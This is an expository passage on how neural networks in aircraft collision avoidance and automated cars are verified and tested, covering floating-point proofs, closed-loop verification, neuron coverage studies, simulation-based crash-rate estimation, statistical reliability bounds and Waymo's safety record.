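Most verification tools treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example using SoftSign, a function used in some neurons and defined as x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A proof that SoftSign never decreases can therefore be correct for real numbers but not hold for the function the computer runs.

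One remedy is to verify the program code instead, but general software verifiers have done this poorly in testing. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

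The file format used to cause further mismatches. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of VNN-LIB, the common language for stating properties, could not specify which type of number a network uses. It also allowed only one network per property, so people merged several networks into one file and verified that file, which was not what they deployed. Version 2.0 removes both limitations, and every set of problems in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in it. However, a tool still has to take the number type into account, and the standard format for the networks themselves still has no formal definition.

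This premise is probably the easiest of the four to repair, and the other three have no comparable fix. Engineers can prove a stricter limit than they need, such as 1.4 instead of 1.5, and then show that rounding error cannot exceed the difference. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding, at least when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Each ACAS Xu property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. An aircraft could receive acceptable advice every second and still collide, for instance if the advice keeps switching between left and right. A proof that rules this out has to include how the aircraft moves.

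### Closed-loop verification

Closed-loop verification combines the network with a mathematical model of the vehicle. The tool starts with a set of possible states, calculates the range of the network's outputs for them, and uses the vehicle model to find all the states that could follow. It repeats this until the manoeuvre is over. If none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe for every starting state in the initial set.

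Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 10 metres per second with a gap of 20 to 21 metres, and the tool has shown that the network brakes at 4 to 5 metres per second squared in all the states below.

| Time | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 to 21 |
| 1 second | 5 to 6 | 12 to 13.5 |
| 2 seconds | 0 to 2 | 8 to 11 |
| At rest | 0 | 7.5 to 11 |

The car always stops at least 7.5 metres short. However, the range of possible gaps has grown from 1 metre to 3.5 metres, and this growth is the main difficulty of the method. The sets also contain states that cannot occur. After one second, a car that has slowed to 5 metres per second has a gap of at least 12.5 metres, but the table also allows 12. Over hundreds of steps, such errors can add up until the calculated set includes a collision that could not happen.

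Engineers can also look for a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. They train a second network, called a certificate, to mark this set. The tool then only has to check a single step from every state, instead of following the car through time. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 problems of this type. Six certificates were valid and six were not, so training a certificate does not guarantee that it is valid. The systems in these problems have two to six state variables and networks of up to about 4,000 parameters.

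Both methods suit controllers that receive a few physical quantities and steer a vehicle with well-understood dynamics. Earlier researchers used closed-loop verification to prove that simplified versions of the collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart. Such a result applies to a real vehicle only to the extent that the vehicle model is accurate. The table above assumes the brakes can deliver 4 metres per second squared, so it would not apply on ice, where they could not. Another set of competition problems models a small drone's dynamics with a neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proof concerns the approximation.

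### Proofs over generated images

Closed-loop methods need a link between the vehicle's state and what the camera records. One way to provide it is to train a generative model, a network that produces an image from a few numbers, and feed its output into the network under test. The combined network then takes a few meaningful numbers as input rather than pixels.

In one example, the task is to steer a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The generator draws the view from the aircraft's distance to the centre line, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network therefore has four inputs instead of one for every pixel. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 of its problems.

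Another set of problems closely resembles the stopped-vehicle hazard. A generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, using four numbers to describe the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12, on networks with up to 68 million parameters. However, the network that estimates the distance was part of the generator's training and is not a detector from a real car.

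These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce. Four numbers may be enough to describe most views of one taxiway, but they cannot describe a city street, so the method suits narrow visual tasks in regular surroundings. The generator will not produce an image of a boat lying in the lane unless it was trained on boats, and no proof about the combined network would reveal that such images are missing.

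### Checking every input and correcting the errors

If a component has few enough possible inputs, engineers can simply check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, does this for open-source imitations of the collision-avoidance system. The networks imitate a table, so the right answer is known for every point in it:

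1. Train the networks on the whole table.
2. Run them on every point and compare their advice with the table's.
3. Store each point where they are wrong, with the right advice, in a small correction table.
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest point and look it up in the correction table. If it is not there, use the network.

The horizontal version has about 2.2 million points, and its networks match the table at 99.65 percent of them. The vertical version has about 36 million points, and its networks match at 97.77 percent. With the corrections, both versions agree with the table at every point. This agreement does not depend on the networks' accuracy, since a less accurate network only needs a larger correction table. The check also makes most of the earlier premises unnecessary, because it runs the actual network instead of reasoning about an idealised one. Engineers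 would still have to repeat the check on the flight computer, where rounding may differ.

The guarantee covers only the points. The horizontal version has 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can place an aircraft 10,000 feet away almost 800 feet to the side of its true position. The original system interpolates between points instead. An earlier, 2021 version of the method proved agreement over the continuous regions between points, but only for one moment of the encounter and fixed speeds.

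The researchers have demonstrated exact correction on the simplified systems, but not a clear memory advantage over a table. The horizontal version takes up 4.8 mebibytes and the vertical one 223, compared with 4,096 for the reduced table of the real system. But the simplified versions store only the best advisory for each point, which fits in a single byte, so a plain list without a network would take about 2 mebibytes for the horizontal version and 35 for the vertical one. The researchers estimate that better encoding would reduce the vertical version to about 20 mebibytes. A network may well be worthwhile for the real system, which has far more points.

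The method suits components that replace a finite table or a known function of a few variables. It cannot work for camera images, because even with only 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, and no table gives the right answer for most of them.

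## Test coverage and simulation

Engineers can prove very little about a neural network that processes camera images on a city street, so they have to choose images and traffic situations to test it on. They may have one of three purposes, each requiring different tests. To find failures, they look for situations in which the car crashes, however rare. To show coverage, they spread tests over a stated range, such as all the weather and lighting in the operational design domain (ODD). To estimate a failure rate, they also need to know how often each situation occurs on the road. A search that produces 300 crashes in 1,000 simulated drives doesn't show that the car crashes on 30 percent of its trips, because the search favors situations that cause crashes.

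### Code coverage

In ordinary software, coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. Suppose a program brakes if the gap ahead is below 30 metres and the speed is above 10 km/h. One test in which it brakes runs every statement. Decision coverage also requires a test in which it does not brake. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision on its own. Here that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the gap condition false, and one with only the speed condition false.

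Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the tests may have run a faulty line only with values that don't trigger the bug.

Even full code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because the code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, and what the network has learned is in its parameters. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that one randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage in most of the networks they tested.

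### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / total number of neurons

The inputs that ran all of the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons. But this result depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example with six neurons, in which one input covers four of them at a threshold of 0 but only one at 0.75.

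The DeepXplore tool generates tests that increase neuron coverage. It compares several networks trained for the same task, so nobody has to label the new images:

1. Start with an image that all the networks label the same way, for example as a car.
2. Change the image step by step to lower one network's confidence in that label, keep the others confident, and raise the output of a neuron that no test has covered.
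3. Allow only plausible changes, such as a darker picture or black specks that resemble dirt on the lens.
4. Stop when the networks disagree, and save the image as a probable error.

Pei and colleagues applied the tool to 15 networks and found thousands of errors. One steering network correctly output a left turn for the original image, but output a right turn into the guard rail for a slightly darker version. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

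### Does neuron coverage help to find errors?

DeepXplore searches for disagreement between models and for coverage at the same time, so its success does not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors found in such studies more likely came from the search for adversarial examples than from coverage. Adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, while natural images are sparse in it. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2019 experiments also found no significant correlation between coverage and the error rate on natural images.

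Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They added a term that rewards more widespread neuron activity to two standard methods for generating adversarial examples, and applied these methods to eight networks that classified digits or small colour pictures, or steered a car. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images and calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three desirable properties.

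| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause an error | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the outputs are spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Deliberately increasing coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse. This result concerns coverage as a target for generating tests, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not conclude that the measure is useless. They also note that researchers have doubted the link between coverage and bugs in ordinary software.

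Later studies mostly agree. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of earlier work, found coverage-driven test generation less effective than a direct search for adversarial examples. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. It found the diversity of the input images more promising.

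By contrast, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that test sets covering more "critical pathways" through a network had a higher failure rate in every network tested. But the method finds these pathways by linking neuron activity to failed tests, so the result supports using them to look for more failures but does not show that a test set covering them is complete.

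The results are probably poor because a bug in a program is usually in a specific part of the code, while a network's error comes from the combined values of many neurons, each of which may also have been active in thousands of correct answers. A test set could activate every neuron in a detector without including a lorry parked at an angle.

### What has replaced neuron coverage

Researchers first tried to refine the measure. Some divided each neuron's output range into sections and counted how many the tests reached. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. Surprise coverage measures how much the neuron outputs for a test image differ from those for the training images. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which surprise coverage rose with the number of errors in test sets of equal size, but the 2021 study of test diversity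 found no significant correlation for one of its two main versions.

Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows why it does not work as a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so more testing lowers the coverage score. NLC avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In experiments, reordering the same images changed the score by up to 10 percent. The score also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

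No single measure had replaced neural coverage by 2026. Guo and colleagues recommend measures that relate directly to the purpose of a test, including coverage of a network's inputs and outputs. Most of the research they surveyed is far removed from driving, since 64 of the 89 papers used the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues report that specialists at a recent seminar saw neural coverage as limited evidence of system safety. They propose generating tests from explicit specifications of how the system should behave, and measuring coverage of that behaviour.

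### Covering the operating conditions

Engineers can also measure how much of the ODD their tests cover. This has the advantage that a gap corresponds to specific untested conditions, such as tunnels at night. They usually start with a catalogue of scenarios, such as following a car or reacting to one that cuts in, and vary the details of each. A common scheme sorts these details into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information.

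The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Suppose engineers describe a scenario using ten factors, such as weather, light, road surface and the type of vehicle ahead, with five possible values each. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would take almost 19 years to run them all.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors appear together in some test. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them.

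| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | between 25 and 50 |
| Every triple of values | 15,000 | at least 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

An eleventh factor would multiply the full set by five, but 50 tests would still cover all pairs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) repeats the argument for this approach from ordinary software, where testing combinations of a few parameters can be very effective at finding faults.

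Covering all pairs of factor values gives only limited assurance about a detector. Suppose it misses a stopped vehicle only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the vehicle is a white trailer. Any three factors have 125 combinations of values, so a set of 50 tests omits at least 60 percent of them. Even a test with the combination that causes the failure shows only one trailer from one angle, and the detector might detect that trailer but miss another. The tests also leave out a boat lying in the lane unless someone has listed boats as a value of "type of vehicle ahead".

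A test catalogue with five weather values puts fog in roughly a fifth of the tests, however rare fog is, so the share of tests that a car passes is not its success rate on the road.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This does not mean ordinary situations are riskier per hour, since most driving is ordinary, but a test catalogue containing only extreme situations would leave out most of those crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore propose something like a driving test, with both normal and dangerous versions of each manoeuvre.

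Predefined scenarios are also limited because they start with the car already in danger. A car may avoid many cut-ins by not lingering in other drivers' blind spots, but a test that begins with a cut-in doesn't measure this.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A program can search for situations that make the car crash, rather than work through a catalogue. It runs a simulation, measures how close the car came to a collision, changes the behaviour of the other road users and tries again.

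In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make a car under test crash on a simulated three-lane motorway. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car. Every tenth of a second, it could make each of them change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations, and it received a reward only when the car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) failed because 99.3 percent of the time steps involved no danger. After the researchers removed those time steps, the network learned to cause crashes.

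In one of these crashes, the car swerved to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit another one beside it, which is a failure an engineer can learn from. In another, three vehicles worked together to box the car in, which real drivers would hardly ever do, and perhaps no car could have escaped. Someone therefore has to check whether each failure is realistic and avoidable before changing the software. A search that finds no crashes is also hard to interpret, because the car may be safe or the search may be poor.

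### Accelerated testing

Feng and colleagues also used dangerous traffic to estimate a crash rate. The technique is called importance sampling. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then give each crash less weight to compensate:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over n drives of crash(x) × P(x)/q(x)

Here x is everything the other vehicles do during a drive, and crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of x in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

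Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one in 100,000 normal drives, and the car never crashes without one. Engineers make it occur in half of 1,000 simulated drives, and the car crashes in 100 of them. They weight each crash by the cut-in's normal probability divided by its simulated probability, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or one crash in 500,000 normal drives. A thousand normal drives would probably have included no cut-in.

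The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the car could crash. In practice, q also has to produce all the important kinds of crash often enough. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes an earlier approach that first finds the most likely dangerous situations and then samples around each of them. This becomes difficult in dense traffic, where many vehicles make many decisions.

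Feng and colleagues let vehicles behave normally most of the time, but a trained network makes selected vehicles do something dangerous at selected moments. The weight of a drive is the product of P/q over all decisions. This ratio is 1 wherever a vehicle behaves normally, so the weights stay manageable.

In their basic experiment, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed about once in 6 million drives in normal simulated traffic and once in 310 in the dangerous traffic. The researchers counted the drives needed for a margin of error of 30 percent:

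| Test | Drives in normal traffic | Drives in dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 kilometres, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

For the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track while its software reacted to virtual vehicles. No one drove 25 million laps for comparison.

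The researchers checked the method by also running 234 million drives in normal simulated traffic. After weighting, the rates of different crash types and the impact speeds matched those from normal traffic within the precision of the experiment. The same dangerous traffic also worked for a second simulated car without retraining, which would help a company that updates its software often. Another way of training the traffic network produced more and more crashes during training but led to an estimate of the crash rate that was too low. Without the drives in normal traffic for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the large number of crashes for a success.

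Liu and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, propose combining both kinds of test. A car first has to handle predefined scenarios. It then drives in accelerated traffic, where they estimate its crash rate. The second test also counts crashes between other vehicles, such as a rear-end collision caused by needless braking. It doesn't require access to the car's software, so an independent organisation could run it.

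### When simulation and reality disagree

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same average as a test in normal simulated traffic. They built that traffic from recordings of real driving and assume that its results represent the real world, but they measured agreement only between two simulations. They also varied only road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and did not test low sun, rain or dirty lenses, which matter most to a camera network.

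Simulation can make a component look worse or better than it is. A detector may miss a simulated pedestrian because the clothing looks artificial, although it would detect a real one. It may also detect every simulated pedestrian but miss a real one against the glare of a wet road. The second error is more dangerous because the simulation shows no failure for engineers to investigate.

Engineers can reduce their dependence on simulation by replacing parts of it with real ones. Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*, review the usual stages:

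| Test | What is real | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Sensors, vehicle and surroundings are all models |
| Hardware in the loop | Also some sensors, control units or actuators | The surroundings are still a model |
| Closed track | The whole car and the road | Few situations, and little of the complexity of real traffic |
| Public road | Everything | Slow and expensive, with dangerous cases left to chance |

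A team can measure how well two test stages agree by running the same scenarios in both. Suppose a car fails 8 of 100 scenarios both in simulation and on the track, 12 only in simulation and 2 only on the track, and passes the other 78 in both. The two stages agree in 86 percent of scenarios, but 12 of the 20 simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulation missed 2 of the 10 real failures. A simulator in which the car never failed would agree with the track in 90 percent of scenarios. Like average accuracy, overall agreement can be high even when a simulator misses every real failure, so a team should report false alarms and missed failures separately.

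Newer simulators learn from data how road users behave. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies three biases in how existing simulations of dangerous traffic represent human behavior, vehicle motion and the frequency of situations. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide a generative model of the traffic. This should make cases like the three cooperating vehicles less common. However, the crash records mostly describe human drivers' mistakes.

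Simulating realistic traffic also does not test a detector if the simulator gives the planner the true position of every vehicle. Engineers then have to generate realistic sensor data or add detection errors to the true positions. As in the stopped-car case, some of the added errors must be correlated from frame to frame.

Running more simulations does not correct any of these problems. Suppose a car crashes once in a million real drives, and four out of five crashes involve glare that the simulator cannot reproduce. An accelerated test's estimates would then approach one crash in 5 million drives. More simulated drives would shrink the margin of error, but the estimate would still be five times too low.

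## Statistical evidence for rare failures

Engineers can avoid a simulator's errors by testing the finished car on real roads and counting its failures, but the car must drive enough for rare failures to occur.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently from hour to hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

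When λn is 3, the probability of completing the test without a failure is about 5 percent. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of completing it without a failure, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate. (The exact numerator is ln 20, or about 2.996.) The limit rises to 4.7/n if the system fails once during the test and to 6.3/n if it fails twice.

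Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need about 34 years.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

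The bound also applies per encounter. The safety goal in the BMW example allows one failure in two million encounters with a stopped vehicle, so engineers would need six million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 300 million hours of driving.

### The case against relying on tests alone

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Ordinary testing takes far too long. Reliability growth models, which project a future failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, do not shorten the testing enough.

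Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if a team can show by means other than testing that the networks rarely miss the same vehicle. If three networks vote and miss vehicles independently, each can miss up to 4 in 10,000, and the team can demonstrate that rate with 7,500 encounters per network. Demonstrating by testing that joint misses occur less than once in two million encounters again takes six million encounters. Butler and Finelli make this objection to software that combines several separately programmed versions, whose designers assume that the versions fail independently.

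Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also consider models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They find that each kind of evidence can justify only limited claims about reliability. Combining them lets engineers justify higher reliability, but not the highest levels. A record without failures is weak evidence by itself. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a simple Bayesian calculation shows that a system that has run for n hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another n hours without failure.

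A flight control program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but these arguments show that nobody can demonstrate it by running the program. Both papers are about conventional software, but the 3/n bound depends on counting failures, so it applies equally to neural networks.

Statistical testing can demonstrate more modest reliability targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses, for example, takes only 30,000 successful tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its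 strictest level, but acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound is valid only under four conditions:

- The tests follow the operational profile, meaning that each situation occurs in testing as often as in real use.
- The hours are independent. If a thousand cars drive through the same foggy evening, they add a thousand hours but only one evening of fog.
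- The system stays the same throughout the test and afterwards.
- Someone notices every failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, a record with none allows a rate of up to 30/n.

Distribution shift breaks the first condition. Suppose a car fails once in 100,000 hours of snow and never otherwise. Its test region has snow 0.1 percent of the time, so its failure rate there is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The company drives 30 million hours, probably sees no failure, and correctly reports an upper limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It then moves to a city with snow 5 percent of the time, where the same car fails at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times the reported limit.

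Retraining breaks the third condition. Strictly speaking, an updated car is a different system, so its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. Few engineers would discard the earlier record entirely, because most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But even a small doubt about an update's safety can lower confidence in the car by more than a very long failure-free record raises it.

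Suppose the old version ran for three billion hours without a failure, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The team thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the update introduced a fault that causes a failure every million hours on average. This possibility adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸, per hour to the expected failure rate, which is ten times the old limit. The team could reduce the addition to 10⁻⁹ by driving the new version for about 2.3 million hours without a failure. That is less than a thousandth of the original test, so the team need not discard all its earlier evidence after an update. However, the calculation depends on the 1 percent probability, which the team cannot measure.

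### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference makes such beliefs explicit. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior. After reviewing a design and its tests, they may only be able to defend one statement, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst prior compatible with that statement.

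*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early treatment of such partial beliefs. It argues that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim and will probably always need expert judgement. Even a small remaining doubt can matter a great deal. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong, so its chance of failing on its next use could be slightly above one in 100.

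Failure-free testing quickly reduces such extreme doubts. Suppose a car must fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of its encounters with stopped vehicles. From development evidence, the engineers are 90 percent confident that it is ten times better than this, with a rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. The worst compatible prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the remaining 10 percent just above 5 × 10⁻⁷, where the car violates the goal but is least likely to reveal it. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the car meets its goal is

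0.9 × e^(−5 × 10⁻⁸ × n) / [0.9 × e^(−5 × 10⁻⁸ × n) + 0.1 × e^(−5 × 10⁻⁷ × n)]

With 1.66 million encounters, the better car has a 92 percent chance of a clean record and the worse one a 44 percent chance. The confidence is therefore 0.828/(0.828 + 0.044), or 95 percent. The table gives the encounters needed for other priors.

| Prior confidence in a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ or less | Failure-free encounters needed for 95 percent confidence in the goal |
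|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6.5 million |
| 80 percent | 3.5 million |
| 90 percent | 1.7 million |
| 95 percent | none |

The ordinary bound requires 6.0 million encounters. A strong prior removes the need for most of that driving, while a weak one requires slightly more driving than no prior. An assessor should be suspicious of the last row, because its whole case depends on the engineers' opinion.

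Engineers can base such an opinion about a brake controller on a long history of similar designs, but they have much less evidence for a retrained network. A company couldn't cite its last twenty releases as having met the goal, because none of them would have driven far enough to show it. Showing it with even 90 percent confidence would take 1.7 million encounters, or about 83 million hours at the rate in the BMW example.

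### Local robustness weighted by use

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have proposed reliability models that obtain evidence from the network itself. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same label. They estimate what share of the inputs in a cell the network gets wrong, which is a measure of local robustness, and weight it by the operational profile:

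P(wrong output) = sum over all cells of P(input is in the cell) × share of wrong outputs in the cell

Suppose 99 percent of real inputs fall in cells where the network is wrong once in 100,000 times, 0.99 percent in cells where it is wrong once in 1,000, and 0.01 percent in cells where it is wrong once in ten. The overall error rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and each group contributes about a third of it. Engineers can use this calculation to see that the smallest group needs attention, although a random test of 10,000 inputs would probably include only about one input from it.

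Engineers can divide the input space into cells and examine every cell when a network has only a few physical inputs. If they divide each of two inputs into ten sections, they get 100 cells. Dividing each pixel of a 28 by 28 pixel image the same way gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, so they can only sample a few.

They also need the probability that the camera will record an image from a given cell, and nobody knows how to measure this reliably. One approach is to compress images into a few numbers with a generative model and estimate the probabilities there, but these estimates depend on how well the model represents real scenes. The result is also an error rate per image, not a crash rate.

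### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the strongest service record of any system with learned components. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
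|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages (about 183, 80 and 3), with the human rates treated as exact. They reflect only chance variation. The last interval is wide because it is based on only three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

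Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. The 2024 paper found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes, and the result has barely changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Because these include scrapes that no human driver would report, three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (IIHS, *Waymo's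 driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That rate, 1.28 per million miles, is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive).

Chance variation in the 64 crashes gives an interval of about 60 to 76 percent for the reduction. The judgement about which crashes to count could matter more, because the reduction would have been 37 percent if the researchers had accepted twice as many. The results also varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. For injury crashes alone, the overall reduction was 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure.

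### Criticisms of the comparison

Part of the gap depends on a correction to the human data. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected this way, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

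The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober person in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed the age of the cars using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's vehicles had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent models of human-driven cars. Sober drivers are harder to isolate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

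Driverless crashes are less likely to cause injuries partly because many of the vehicles are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28 percent of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers. The driverless share rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, so empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the difference. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries is due to empty vehicles.

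Companies also write their own crash descriptions. Jang had a language model judge from these descriptions which party hit the other, then compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7 of them. Researchers who rely on the descriptions may therefore underestimate how often automated vehicles hit the other party.

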